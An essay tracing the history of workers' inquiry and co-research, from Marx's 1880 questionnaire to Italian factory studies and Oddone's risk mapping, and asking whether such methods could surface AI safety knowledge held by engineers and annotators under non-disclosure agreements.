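# Workers' inquiry as a way to learn about AI risks from engineers and annotators bound by non-disclosure agreements

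## What is a workers' inquiry, and why consider one for AI companies?

Workers' inquiry is research into a workplace from the standpoint of the people who work there, meant to inform what they do next. Socialists invented it in the nineteenth century to find out what went on inside factories, and Marxists have continued it since. More recently, researchers have applied it to the AI industry. The engineers who train AI models, and the contract workers who rate and label the models' outputs, are well placed to see a problem before outsiders do, but many of them have signed non-disclosure agreements that limit what they may say about it.

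Outsiders have to work from limited information about AI companies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, studied the leading companies' public hiring pages because most of their strategy is private. An advert for a camera engineer, for instance, suggests a device with a camera. The method is clever, but no job advert will reveal that a team cut a safety test short. Facts like that, about how a company trains, tests or deploys a model or what went wrong along the way, count as safety-relevant knowledge if they would change an outsider's estimate of the harm the system could do.

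Woodcock (2014), in *The Workers' Inquiry from Trotskyism to Operaismo*, takes "workers' inquiry" to mean investigating a workplace from the worker's point of view, though he admits the term is somewhat ambiguous. He distinguishes it from academic studies of workplaces, which are only research, because a workers' inquiry is also a political project. Someone who just wants to learn about dangerous models might be willing to drop the politics. It is less clear whether the method still works without them, and its history gives some reason for doubt.

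### Marx's hundred questions

Karl Marx's *A Workers' Inquiry* appeared in the French journal *La Revue socialiste* on 20 April 1880. It has a hundred numbered questions (some historians count 101) for workers to answer by post. Lassere and Monferrand (2019), in *Inquiry*, divide it into four parts: the place and type of work; hours and living costs; wages and dealings with the employer; and the state, workers' organisations and strikes.

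An official investigation in England had exposed factory conditions, and a ten-hour day and limits on child labour had followed. Marx hoped to push the French government into a similar investigation. He thought workers had to supply the facts because "they alone can describe with full knowledge the misfortunes" they suffered.

A good number of the questions concern safety. Marx asked about ventilation, metallic dust and industrial diseases, about guards on the machinery and appliances against fire, and about whether government inspectors did their duty. Question 21 reads: "Mention the accidents which have taken place in your personal knowledge." A safety researcher could send that to the staff of an AI company today without changing a word. The motive for answering would differ, though. In 1880 the person filling in the form was the one who stood to lose a hand. Much of the harm that people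 fear from AI would fall on strangers, so an engineer has less of a personal stake in describing it. (Content moderators, who spend their days looking at disturbing material, are closer to Marx's case.)

Marx also promised not to publish any name without permission, though he asked for names and addresses so that the editors could write back. This promise helps a worker whose employer wants to know who has been talking. It does less for someone whose contract covers the information itself, because telling the researcher breaks the contract even if no name is published.

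In Notes from Below's *Introduction* to a 2022 collection on Marx's questionnaire, Clark McAllister corrects historians' long-held belief that nobody replied. *La Revue socialiste* distributed 25,000 copies and in July 1880 thanked the readers who had already responded, although nobody has found their answers. A Dutch socialist paper reprinted the questions that October, and 58 replies to that version survive. The Dutch editor, Domela Nieuwenhuis, asked for workers' help so that he could carry out his own survey and analysis. McAllister criticizes him for this, and it is a fair early example of what critics now call extractive research, which takes knowledge from people for someone else's use and leaves them no control over it. Despite this flaw, the Dutch effort eventually led to workers taking a significant part in a national inquiry that the Dutch state held in 1887, which is roughly what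 Marx had wanted from France.

In Russian-ruled Poland, the police arrested socialists for possessing the journal that had printed Marx's questions. A successor paper's editors told readers in 1886 that anyone without a printed questionnaire should write his own. They added that there were other ways to get letters out of the country, but that they couldn't describe them in print.

### Worker accounts in the United States and France

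The next version, by the Johnson-Forest Tendency, dropped the questionnaire. This small American group took its name from the pseudonyms of two Marxist writers, C.L.R. James and Raya Dunayevskaya. According to Viewpoint Magazine's *Workers' Inquiry* (2013), a history of the method, James suggested that Phil Singer, a worker at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, write down his frustrations in a diary. The group published the result in 1947 as *The American Worker*, with Singer using the name Paul Romano and a theoretical essay by Grace Lee Boggs.

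In *The American Worker*, Romano wrote for other workers and had little patience with intellectuals, some of whom had answered his draft with "So what?" He described oil rashes, smoke, and a man close to breakdown beside his machine. The company told its men to report even the smallest cut to the plant hospital, but they often didn't, because they feared being marked as careless in this factory or any other. The hospital's records would therefore have undercounted injuries, and it took someone on the shop floor to explain why.

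As evidence, these texts have serious weaknesses, which Viewpoint Magazine sets out at length. Romano generalises from his own feelings to those of other workers, and never says where his factory is. The group had good reason to use pseudonyms in the McCarthy years, when its newspaper had as many as 75 infiltrators, but it disguised much more than names. *Indignant Heart* (1952), the life of a Black car worker named Si Owens, moves his childhood from Alabama to Tennessee. Another member, Constance Webb, wrote it from what he told her, and the group hid her role. Two women signed *A Woman's Place* (1953), a pamphlet about housework, but only one of them wrote it. Owens later argued that the changes did not make his book less true, since his early years could have been those of almost any Black Southerner. That argument might be enough for a pamphlet meant mainly to make readers recognise their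 own lives, but not for someone trying to establish whether a particular company ran a particular test.

The pamphlet found keen readers in France. Socialisme ou Barbarie, a group around Cornelius Castoriadis and Claude Lefort that had split from the French Trotskyists, translated it in its journal. Lefort then set out a method in Socialisme ou Barbarie's *Proletarian Experience* (1952). He wanted workers to write about their own experience, and he listed what he hoped to learn under four heads:

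- the worker's relation to the job, including whether he knows where the part he is working on comes from
- his relations with workmates, foremen and managers
- his life outside the factory
- his knowledge of the workers' movement and its past

The question about the part would suit an annotator who rates answers from a model that nobody has named.

Lefort rejected large anonymous surveys. He argued that thousands of answers a researcher could only count would be useless, because answers make sense together only when each belongs to a definite person. He didn't need real names (Romano was a pseudonym), but he did need to know which answers came from the same person. In a small team of engineers, linking a person's answers may be enough to identify them. Lefort also had doubts about his own method, because a person writing alone loses sight of what workers do together, and he could not settle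 who had the right to interpret the accounts.

In Viewpoint Magazine's *Workers' Inquiry in Socialisme ou Barbarie* (2013), a man who belonged to the group from 1952 to 1958 gives a less flattering explanation for the preference. The group couldn't have run a real inquiry, because it had only about a dozen active members at its core, three or four of them workers, and its journal sold or gave away barely 200 copies. After *The American Worker*, the journal printed narratives only from the group's own working members, and the group's politics coloured them. In 1954, a handful of workers at the Renault plant in Billancourt, which employed some 30,000 people, started their own secret paper. They had to pass it from hand to hand and could not meet openly, which made it hard to keep in touch with interested readers.

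Castoriadis used this material on car plants to argue, in 1958, that every enterprise has a double structure. It has a formal organisation, shown on management's charts, and an informal one through which people actually get the work done, sometimes by ignoring the charts. An AI company's published safety procedure is part of the formal organisation, but whether anyone follows it in the week before a release depends on the informal one.

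### The Italian turn

In 1961 Raniero Panzieri, a dissident Italian socialist, launched the journal *Quaderni Rossi* ("Red Notebooks") in Turin. The current that grew around it became known as operaismo, or workerism. Its young intellectuals knew the American and French accounts in translation, but they had more specific questions about how new machinery and management had changed factory work, and why workers at the car maker FIAT had stayed out of the strikes that hit other firms. They interviewed workers and union activists and wrote up the results to guide future struggles. According to Steve Wright's history in Zerowork's *Quaderni Rossi*, they got into the factory with the cooperation of the local trade union.

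Some in the group, including Romano Alquati, wanted to go further and do co-research (*conricerca*), in which workers and outside researchers investigate together over a long period and the research is itself part of collective action. Others thought this was the best method but not feasible. Vittorio Rieser, whom Woodcock quotes, said it required workers who were already organised, or whom the researchers were organising, and the group had neither at FIAT. Co-research at an AI company would have to meet the same condition, and the two main groups of workers there, engineers and annotators, meet it in very different ways.

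### Engineers and annotators

Frontier AI engineers are the research and engineering staff of the companies that build the most capable models. Annotators label data, rate model answers or moderate content, usually for a contractor or through an online platform. Both groups help make the same model, though they may never speak to each other. Engineers choose the data and run the training that gives the model its general abilities. Annotators write sample answers, compare the model's attempts and flag harmful ones, and engineers use this work to adjust how the model behaves. Engineers then test, release and monitor the model, while annotators may continue to check its output.

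Brookings' *Researchers United* puts pay packages for standout researchers at $5 million or more a year, and cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The pay figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer earns, but people who are hard to replace have some power over their employer, and a few have started to use it together. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise, a first for a frontier AI company according to Obsolete's *AI Worker Power Is Near Its Peak*. Scarcity is also a drawback for an inquiry, because if only six people know a fact and it gets out, the company has a short list of suspects.

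Annotators have little of that power. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by a union and a campaign group, calls them the "first line of defense against model failures" and notes that the public only occasionally sees them. Annotators typically work by the hour or the task, and a contractor can end an assignment at short notice. An annotator who speaks out may lose next month's rent, which is less than the fortune an engineer may give up but quite possibly a stronger deterrent.

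### Four terms from contracts and law

If an engineer sees a model fail a safety test shortly before its release, four legal ideas affect what she can do with that knowledge.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a worker promises not to share confidential information. Telling a researcher running an inquiry about a failed test would probably break the NDA, just as telling a journalist would.

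A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. A worker who has signed one could break it by calling her employer reckless, even if she relied only on the company's own press releases, because the clause covers criticism whether or not the facts behind it are public.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The recipe for training the model is a likely example, while the bare fact that the model failed a test is a less obvious one. The law itself protects trade secrets, so a company can sue over one even if the person who revealed it never signed an NDA.

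A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, because of what the report contains and who receives it. An engineer who tells a regulator that her company has broken a safety law may well qualify. She generally can't count on the same protection when she talks to researchers and colleagues conducting a workers' inquiry, because they are not a regulator.

### An untested combination

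*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, describes an adaptation of Marxist workers' inquiry for annotators, in which data workers act as "community researchers" and help to shape the design, interpretation and framing of the research. Nobody appears to have published a full co-research project with engineers at a frontier lab. One of the closest examples is an anonymous survey by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, which is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI plans to publish a report and use the findings in its own work, so the engineers mainly supply answers, much as Nieuwenhuis's Dutch workers did. Part of the design question for engineers is how much of a method developed in car factories could work for people who may not be free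 to describe their work.

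## How did co-research work in the Italian factories?

In 1955 the FIOM, the metalworkers' union tied to the Italian Communist Party, lost the election for the body that represented workers inside FIAT. Party leaders took the defeat as a sign that factory workers had given up on revolution. *Italian Operaismo* (Roggero 2023) describes the circular reasoning that followed. The leaders asked their activists in the factories what was going on, the activists said nothing was, and the leaders concluded that they had been right.

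A few people tried asking the workers directly. From the end of 1956, Giovanni Carocci ran an inquiry at FIAT with help from Vittorio Rieser and Aris Accornero, which Musso (2020) says was published in 1958. Also in 1956, Roberto Guiducci proposed a research institute in which the people being studied would also be "co-researchers", but he never got it going. *L'enquête ouvrière opéraïste par ses archives*, Allavena's study of the workerists' surviving papers, traces the Italian new left's use of the term to this proposal.

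Romano Alquati moved to Turin in 1960, when he was about twenty-five. He had learned his politics in Cremona from Danilo Montaldi, an independent Marxist who studied workers by talking to them, and according to Viewpoint Magazine he already hung around factory gates. He also had help from the CGIL, the left-wing confederation to which the FIOM belonged. The CGIL had admitted after 1955 that it hadn't properly studied how factory work was changing, and its Turin branch was willing to let the young intellectuals around *Quaderni Rossi* try.

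### The report on FIAT

Alquati and his associates interviewed workers whom FIAT had hired since the late 1950s, along with some of the union's longtime activists. He presented the results to a conference of Turin Socialists in early 1961 as the "Report on the New Forces".

The group began by checking FIAT's reputation for high wages, valuable skills and good careers. Zerowork reports that FIAT's wages had fallen behind those of many other Italian firms. Most of the workers hired since 1958 were still in the lowest grade, many of them on the assembly line, and the careers FIAT promised the young technicians it trained did not exist. The newer workers' favourite word for the place was "absurd", though it could take them three or four years to reach that view. Only a minority concluded they should organise against the company, and the keenest of them wanted little to do with the union.

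Each worker knew his own grade and pay. The inquiry involved comparing these facts across workers, which didn't require anyone to leak a document.

Alquati concluded that open conflict was about to return to FIAT, and in 1962 it did. He deserves credit, because much of the left thought FIAT's workers were docile and in love with consumer goods. But metalworkers elsewhere in the north had been striking since 1959, so the prediction was less bold than it may sound, and one correct forecast can't show that a method is reliable. Zerowork calls Alquati's report "somewhat impressionistic and rudimentary".

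### A summer at Olivetti

Olivetti made typewriters and calculators in Ivrea, about forty miles from Turin. Its late owner, Adriano Olivetti, had been famous as an enlightened employer and had hired left-wing intellectuals to study his workforce. Alquati's *Organic Composition of Capital and Labor Power at Olivetti 1961* (2013), the English translation of part of an article he wrote that winter, reports the workers' complaint that sociology had flourished there "by experimenting on us" while the company tried out new work rhythms.

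The Turin Socialists offered Alquati a small fee to prepare a party conference on Olivetti, and put him in touch with their activists in the factory. Communist activists also joined in, some more eagerly than the Socialists. At the preliminary meetings, everyone said they would do nothing for a project that would end up in a book or an article, but would fully support one that helped to organise people in the factory.

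Two activists started the work, about ten more joined them, and over the summer of 1961 they held discussions with a hundred workers. They began with ordinary interviews because they needed some facts to discuss, though Alquati admitted that this made them outside observers. He thought that a worker on his own tended either to repeat the company's version or to vent, and that neither changed him.

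In later talks, the group shared what other workers had told them, including ideas about what to do, and the conversations became more searching. Some very young workers who were new to politics then began holding discussions themselves. A few did small research projects on questions that had come up and reported back. The group also returned to people it had already spoken to. Alquati insisted that the purpose was to build lasting ties from which a political organisation could grow, not "to complete an interview for an inquiry".

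This procedure depends on sharing each person's account with the next. That was how the discussion improved at Olivetti, but an outsider who did this among engineers bound by NDAs would spread confidential information a little further with every conversation.

### What the Olivetti workers described

The discussions started from the participants' jobs and covered machine shops, presses, the foundry, maintenance, design, accounts and the stores, though the published article concentrates on the assembly lines for one typewriter and two calculators. Alquati said he had not attempted a statistically representative sample.

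Assembly workers would say they had "only their hands", then immediately talk about "the equipment", meaning the conveyors. A conveyor linked the workstations and set their rhythm, and someone elsewhere controlled it. It pushed all the operations towards the shortest time any of them needed, and the line got faster every month. Alquati concluded that the conveyor had taken over organising the work from the supervisor, who mostly dealt with the system's errors.

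Management could still speed up a line by placing a few fast workers at the right points. The other workers called them *ruffiani*, or toadies. According to Zerowork, the fast workers' output also set the piecework norms for everyone else.

Alquati describes how Olivetti's production extended into small workshops that made its parts. In one type of workshop, a former worker, perhaps even the village's Communist mayor, had sixty young women assembling components by hand, and he complained to the union when they went on strike. Alquati argued that such a workshop was simply a department of the big firm under another name. Much the same could be said of some annotation contractors today.

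He also found that workers cooperated in ways the company had not planned. Technicians moved around the factory more than other workers, so they saw more of it and could tell people how others elsewhere were resisting. Antonio Negri, who belonged to a related group near Venice, recognised something similar in a petrochemical plant there. In his account, which Zerowork quotes, nobody had set out to commit sabotage, but one imperfect operation followed another until the product was useless. No single worker could have reported such a failure, because nobody saw all of it.

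In Alquati's account, workers at Olivetti would first repeat the official line about how well the company planned everything. Then they would add that too many important things still didn't work, and that Olivetti must be studying "organised disorganisation". A safety researcher would want to know which things didn't work, but Alquati treated the remark mainly as evidence that a worker on his own, without theory, could not see the deeper contradictions of capitalism. He had also reconstructed the quotation, and Allavena points out that nobody knows how closely it follows what anyone said.

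### Technical and political class composition

The workerists developed the idea of class composition to connect what workers said about machines with what they said about one another. They later divided it into technical and political composition. Technical composition is how production arranges the workforce: who does which task, with what skills and machinery, and at what pace. Political composition is how far those workers act together and by what means, such as a union, a wildcat strike or a quiet slowdown. Viewpoint Magazine describes co-research as a way to detect coming conflict in the gap between the two.

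At FIAT, for example, the technical side of the change began in 1949, when the company started breaking skilled jobs into smaller tasks. After 1953 it brought in machines that needed little or no training to operate, then filled the lines with inexperienced young people. On the political side, these recruits distrusted the FIOM, a union that older, skilled men had built. Someone who knew how the work had changed could see why a recruit might be furious with the company and still not vote for the FIOM, whereas union votes alone would have suggested that the workers were content.

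*Outline of a Pamphlet on FIAT 1967* (Viewpoint Magazine, 2013), a later workerist draft, approaches the subject through Marx's definition of cooperation, which includes people who follow one plan while working in "different but connected processes". Engineers and annotators would fit that definition.

The terms "technical composition" and "political composition" are useful but rough. Alquati usually gets the credit for inventing the concept of class composition, but Wright, in *Why Read Alquati Today?*, could not find a systematic account of it in Alquati's work. In 1991 Alquati wanted to drop both adjectives. He complained that "technical" left out culture and organisation, which he thought mattered more than technique.

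### Half an article and a riot

Alquati wrote up the Olivetti work in five parts, although the activists there had said they didn't want an article. *Quaderni Rossi* printed the first two in its issues of June 1962 and June 1963, but cut the sections on incentives and piecework, which had exposed the union's mistakes. The other three parts, which Alquati thought were the most important, covered the workers' struggles, their attitudes and how they might organise. These remained unpublished. He also complained that the article had come out too late to be useful in the metalworkers' strike of 1962.

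According to Zerowork, the journal's first issue sold out within weeks and interested union officials, workplace activists and politicians. But Allavena went through the publisher's sales records and concluded that the journal sold few copies, and only to intellectuals. These accounts could both be true if the first printing was small, but the sales records are better evidence of whether the findings got back to the shop floor.

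In the summer of 1962 FIAT's workers finally joined a major strike. In July, after the UIL, the smallest of the three main union confederations, signed a separate agreement with the company, hundreds of people besieged the union's offices in Piazza Statuto. Many of them were UIL members from FIAT. Union and party leaders blamed provocateurs, and some blamed *Quaderni Rossi*. Raniero Panzieri, the journal's founder, tried desperately to dissociate the group from the riot, but its links with the CGIL collapsed. The group had reached workers without FIAT's permission, but it had relied on the CGIL, which could withdraw its support.

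The group split in 1963. Alquati left with Negri and the philosopher Mario Tronti to found *Classe Operaia* ("Working Class"), and Panzieri stayed with the old journal until his death in 1964. Late in 1963 Romolo Gobbi, one of Alquati's allies, stood trial for producing an unauthorised paper that circulated at FIAT and discussed sabotage. He protested that the prosecutors had missed his argument that sabotage could achieve only limited results.

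### The argument about sociology

Some members of the group distrusted sociology as a bourgeois science. Panzieri said at a seminar in Turin in September 1964 that they were being dogmatic. The Spanish version, *Uso socialista de la encuesta obrera*, explains that the published text is a transcript of a tape of the seminar.

*Socialist uses of workers' inquiry* (Panzieri, 1965, in English translation) calls Marx's *Capital* an outline of a sociology. Panzieri thought academic sociologists' findings were mostly correct but limited, because they studied small topics separately from the larger conflict between workers and employers. He thought socialists could use their tools and correct for this limitation. He also argued that studying capital could not show what workers thought. Someone had to investigate directly, or the group's view of the workers, whether optimistic or pessimistic, would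 have no basis.

Rieser, who had helped Carocci at FIAT and was now one of the journal's main researchers, also wrote a text for the seminar. He wanted the group to use the inquiry to check for any distortions its own politics might introduce, since made-up knowledge would be useless to it. That is a sensible answer to the suspicion that militants find what they hope to find, but it only works if the group acts on it.

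Panzieri particularly wanted "hot" inquiry, carried out on the spot during a conflict, because he believed people's values change when they are fighting. By contrast, Armano stresses in *Outlines of a Critique of Digitalization and Challenges for Class Autonomy* that Alquati's co-research was also meant for quiet periods, before conflict came into the open.

Alquati gave his side of the argument thirty years later, in *Co-Research and Workers' Inquiry* (1994), where he names two differences between the methods. A workers' inquiry lasts only a few months, so the outside researchers never establish themselves among the workers. It also produces only knowledge, and leaves the use of that knowledge to a separate political body that does no research of its own. Co-research is ongoing and is itself a form of political action.

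The two men disagreed less than this suggests, because Panzieri also thought that inquiry should not be separated from building political relations with workers. By Alquati's own test, it is doubtful that Olivetti counts as co-research. The discussions he counted took one summer, and a party had commissioned them for its conference. He still called the work "militant co-research" when he looked back on it in 1975. He accepted that inquiries could be useful at the start of co-research, and Olivetti may have been an early stage that did not develop further.

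Alquati acknowledged that trained sociologists begin with research skills that assembly workers don't yet have, and he thought a project that refused to use those skills would be weak. The workers were to become "barefooted" researchers and aim for the highest level they could reach. The sociologists were to get no extra say in political decisions. (Frontier AI engineers might well be more skilled than the researchers in anything technical.) Alquati left open whether, and how, researchers should give what they learn back to the people they have studied.

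### Did they really do it?

Allavena gained access to nearly 5,000 documents in three archives, and he doubts that "co-research" describes what the workerists did in the 1960s. He found only three substantial periods of inquiry. The first was at FIAT and Olivetti in 1960–61. Liliana Lanzardo, another of the journal's researchers, then ran a few test interviews in 1964–65, and the Turin group followed these with a longer series up to 1967.

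The members who wrote up the FIAT inquiry of winter 1960–61 openly acknowledged that they had hoped it would develop from a group of co-researchers, but had given up on this and concentrated on defining their hypotheses and terms.

The later interviews were even more conventional. For the tests, workers came one at a time to the journal's office, a flat in central Turin, and answered questions that the researchers had written. By 1965 the list had grown to 116 questions, more than Marx's had. One man from Mirafiori, FIAT's main plant, needed seven and a half hours over four sittings to answer them. As far as Allavena can tell, none of the workers in the first round took part in the group's activities afterwards. He also found no document showing that anyone had analysed the transcripts.

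He makes a partial exception for *La Voce Operaia* ("The Workers' Voice"), a paper that members of the group and FIAT workers published between July 1966 and March 1968. It reported on disputes inside the plant and ran short questionnaires, including one about relations with foremen. But one of the intellectuals admitted in a 1967 letter that a workers' editorial board had never existed. Two or three workers sometimes wrote articles, and the rest supplied news for the intellectuals to write up. The intellectuals showed the workers the proofs as far as they could, and they often read them together at meetings.

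This is strong evidence about *Quaderni Rossi* after 1964. It is weaker on Alquati, whose papers from the *Classe Operaia* inquiries are missing and were apparently destroyed in 1978. Allavena had to rely on the published article to see how Alquati used what Olivetti workers told him. The story that young Olivetti workers did their own research therefore depends largely on Alquati's account. It is believable, but it describes only one summer at one company. The Italians themselves seldom managed co-research, which is relevant to anyone who wants to bring it to an AI lab.

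### Seven features

Alquati never drew up a checklist, and Viewpoint Magazine describes his practice as one that nobody could reduce to a formal method. Still, the same seven features keep coming up in what he and others wrote about it:

- Shared authorship. Alquati defined co-research as research alongside people who had previously been only the objects of interviews, in a passage that Wright quotes. At Olivetti this meant that some workers investigated questions of their own, although the article carried Alquati's name alone.
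- Access without the employer's permission. Olivetti's house sociologists worked for the company, whereas Alquati came in through party activists on the shop floor.
- Group discussion. Alquati described the work at Olivetti as "discussion and co-research with the workers themselves", and the meetings over the proofs of *La Voce Operaia* are a better-documented example. Turin's later inquiries into health hazards at work also relied on it.
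- Detailed description of the work. The Olivetti article follows the order of the discussions, which began with people describing their jobs.
- Long duration. This is the first of the two differences that Alquati named in 1994, and the one that Olivetti meets least well.
- Return of findings to workers. The Olivetti group took what it had learned back into further conversations, though Alquati never settled how this should work in general.
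- A link to action. The Olivetti activists made it a condition of helping at all, and in 1994 it became Alquati's second difference.

Some of these features can be used without the others. A researcher could get a detailed description of a job from one worker in an afternoon, with no group and no plan of action. But people at Olivetti agreed to talk because of the action, so a researcher who leaves it out needs to give workers another reason to talk.

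### What "militant" and "non-extractive" meant

In this tradition, a militant is a committed political activist. Roggero adds that militants always act as part of a collective and deliberately take one side's point of view. The researchers handed out leaflets at factory gates and argued openly for the workers to win. According to Viewpoint Magazine, they also looked for jobs that would support their politics and put their careers second. Allavena, by contrast, thinks most of the militancy lay in how the intellectuals later used workers' testimony in arguments with orthodox Marxists.

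In 1961, Olivetti's activists refused to help with one more book, a complaint that lies behind the later term "non-extractive". The activists wanted the research to leave them better organised, which is a stricter demand than the term usually implies today. They didn't ask to approve quotations or appear as co-authors, and even a courteous study that shared its drafts could count as extractive if it didn't help them organise. Alquati didn't use the term in either the Olivetti article or the 1994 text.

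### Reprisals at FIAT

Workers at FIAT had good reasons to be careful. Employers in Italian factories of the 1950s were on the offensive against the left, but Della Rocca (2020), in *Il lavoro ai tempi della Commissione parlamentare di inchiesta*, thinks the bargain that came with mass production mattered more. It offered workers secure jobs, good pay and more to buy in return for obedience. FIAT could offer this because, for a time, its pay for semi-skilled work was among the best in the north. A well-paid AI engineer with shares in her company has a similar bargain.

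FIAT also kept files on its employees. *Producers, Saboteurs, Overlookers. The "Factory Courts" at Fiat, 1953* cites the standard book on them, Bianca Guidetti Serra's *Le schedature Fiat* ("The FIAT Files"). Accornero named his book about the company *Fiat confino*, after the internal exile (*confino*) that the Fascist state imposed on its opponents.

The researchers faced hostility too, though they had less to lose. According to Roggero, when they went to factory gates in the 1960s without the backing of a party or union, people shouted at them and sometimes attacked them. Any worker who wanted to talk to them would have had to do so in front of that crowd.

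Many of the obstacles to an inquiry at an AI company are therefore old. FIAT also watched its workers, could end their careers, and paid them well enough to give them a reason to keep quiet. The workers had also met researchers who took what they wanted and left. The Italian researchers partly addressed these problems by, for example, meeting workers away from the plant and approaching them through activists they already trusted.

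The co-researchers had no method for dealing with contractual secrecy, and they do not seem to have needed one. Alquati printed the names of Olivetti's departments and products, and described how its lines sped up from month to month. Neither he nor Allavena mentions a confidentiality agreement as a reason for anyone's silence. A FIAT worker who talked was in danger because the company might punish him if it found out. An engineer under an NDA faces that danger too, and would also be breaching a contract.

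## Has research led by workers found hazards that experts missed?

In 1958, workers from an asbestos factory in Grugliasco, near Turin, asked a union doctor, Ivar Oddone, how they could make their lung disease worse. If it got bad enough, they could qualify as unfit and leave with an occupational illness pension. Marchetto (2024), a former FIAT worker and metalworkers' official, tells the story in *La Salute e il Lavoro*.

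Their question made sense under the rules of the time. Dangerous jobs earned a supplement, which Marchetto puts at 26 lire an hour, and unions bargained to raise such payments. *Bread and Poison* (Barca, 2012) reports that Italian compensation law freed employers from liability for accidents and illnesses that developed slowly. Employers therefore had little financial reason to remove a hazard, and workers lost their supplement if the hazard was removed.

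The inquiries at FIAT and Olivetti were mainly about exploitation, and any hazards they found were incidental. Oddone and the workers he met set out to study hazards, so their work is a better test of whether this kind of research can find them.

### The Turin model

Oddone, a Communist and former wartime partisan, spoke in 1961 at a union seminar about deaths at Farmitalia, a drug company whose workers handled carcinogens. The seminar produced the slogan "health is not for sale". Marchetto recalls that many workers and officials replied, "but we don't give it away either".

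Companies did not let outside observers into the factories, so Oddone's group tried interviewing FIAT workers at the gates and after work. *Deciphering Harm* (Graziano, 2025) reports that these interviews produced little the group could turn into demands. The doctor didn't know the names of the tools, and the workers couldn't follow his medical terms. In Mirafiori Accordi e Lotte's *Dispensa Ambiente di Lavoro INAIL* (2006), Oddone explains that they had to build a new language to connect the two.

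The result was a handbook, *L'ambiente di lavoro* ("The Work Environment"), which a union medical commission wrote with activists from FIAT's Mirafiori plant. It came out in the late 1960s (accounts differ on the year), and more than 130,000 copies circulated. It sorted hazards into four groups. Muniz, Brito and colleagues (2013), in *Ivar Oddone e sua contribuição para o campo da Saúde do Trabalhador*, trace these to what people pictured when they thought about a house, a factory and tiredness:

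- conditions that also exist in a home, such as temperature, light, noise, ventilation and damp
- dust, gases, fumes and vapours
- physical effort
- other causes of fatigue, such as monotony, pace, anxiety and responsibility

A worker could use this list without knowing any chemistry. It also gave the last group, which no instrument could measure, the same importance as dust.

The people who filled it in were a "homogeneous group", which Reich and Goldman define in *Italian occupational health* (1984) as workers doing a similar task in a single section. Because they shared the same conditions, they could check one another's accounts. An observation became a finding once the group had discussed and accepted it, a step called consensual validation. Under the principle of non-delegation, the exposed workers also decided what to demand, instead of leaving that to the company doctor or even a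 sympathetic one. Oddone and his co-authors wrote that workers didn't need a technician, even one from the far left, to recover their point of view for them.

The groups' findings went onto "raw" risk maps, which showed where the hazards were and how many people they affected. In the version Marchetto describes, public health staff drew the map on a large poster from what the workers' delegates told them. The delegates took it back to the factory, where other delegates corrected it. They could then show it to a mass meeting. Oddone later said that people had made thousands of these maps in Italy in the 1960s and 1970s.

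In the mid-1970s, Oddone also tried a technique called "instructions to the double" with about fifteen FIAT workers. He asked each worker to tell him everything he would need to know to take their place without anyone noticing. If they drifted into opinions or Marxist jargon, someone interrupted and asked for plain instructions, as if they were teaching a person to drive. This brought out details that no manual contained, including secret breaks and homemade guards on tools. Oddone's team acknowledged that the technique captured a worker's picture of what he did, which might differ from what he actually did. An engineer who gave instructions this detailed would probably soon break her NDA.

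### Line 5 of the foundry

Mirafiori Accordi e Lotte's *Il caso Fonderie di Mirafiori* (2012) reproduces a June 1979 case about a foundry line with 220 workers. In one department, the 26 workers on a shift stood all day knocking sand and excess iron off engine blocks, about 1,300 blocks a day. Five or six of the workers used pneumatic hammers.

The group rated each hazard with one to three plus signs. Noise, dust, vibration and pace all got three, while responsibility got one. Twenty of the 26 reported hearing trouble, the same number had pain in their arms, and half had stomach aches. Besides the hammers, an obvious source of noise, they listed machines in the next department and the extractor fans over their own line, which were there to protect them from dust.

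Technicians from the city's local health unit then judged the noise extremely harmful and calculated a risk index of 104 decibels, which took account of exposure time. They warned that the pneumatic hammers released the smallest and most dangerous particles of silica. They proposed limiting work with the hammers to four hours a day, enclosing the noisiest machines, and using automatic machines for the hammer work, which the department had apparently once done before getting rid of the machines. An outside expert could have measured the noise in an afternoon but would probably not have known about the old machines.

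The experts had not missed the noise. FIAT had measured it in 1973, although the workers complained that the company had not agreed the method with them and never gave them the results. Unions had denounced the silica in a leaflet in 1968. Doctors already knew that noise causes deafness and that silica damages the lungs. The group supplied the local facts: which machines were responsible, how many people had symptoms, and what the company had already tried.

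Evidence of what changed is patchier. *Il caso Fucine* (Mirafiori Accordi e Lotte, 2012) reports that the foundry dispute led to maps of the other Mirafiori plants, and that in July 1977 the company agreed to treat two batteries of presses as priority areas for noise and irritants, though an agreement on priorities is not evidence of repairs. Marchetto makes much larger claims. He counts more than 10,000 company disputes in the metal industry that ended in written agreements between 1968 and 1977, and says that cleaning up workplaces became Italian firms' biggest expense. These figures come from a union man, and he gives some of the credit to new technology and to employers who acted on their own.

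### Article 9

Outside researchers in the early inquiries had to work without access to the factory. Article 9 of the Workers' Statute of 1970 gives workers, through their representatives, the right to check whether the employer is following the rules on accidents and occupational disease, and to promote research into ways of protecting their health. According to Barca, after the statute passed, workers could bring independent experts into the plant to test conditions.

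In 1972 the region of Lombardy set up public medical services, known as SMALs, to help put this right into practice. A factory's union representatives could call in the doctors, who measured the hazards, told the employer what to fix, and discussed the results with the workers. Barca describes two cases.

At the Terzago steel plant near Milan, SMAL doctors found that 30 percent of the workers were already partly deaf and another 36 percent had chronic acoustic shock. They brought in outside engineers and proposed ways to reduce the noise. At Metal-Lamina, a metal plant in Assago, the doctors found lead dust at ten times the legal limit and immediately sent eight of the thirteen smelters to hospital. The company threatened to close, but eventually did everything the doctors had asked and invited them to become its safety consultants.

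These two discoveries are the best documented, and neither began with the workers who were most exposed. At Terzago the neighbours complained about the noise, and the owners made the workers shut the windows, which made it louder inside. At Metal-Lamina, workers at the plant next door complained about the smoke. The smelters told the doctors that five dogs had died in their plant within a year. They had seen a fairly clear warning sign, but it took outsiders with a right of entry to act on it.

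The right also had limits. Montedison, a chemical company partly owned by the state, kept opposing the doctors' entry, arguing that its own medical service looked after its workers. Article 9 concerns workers' own health, so it would do little to help an engineer whose employer was endangering people outside the company.

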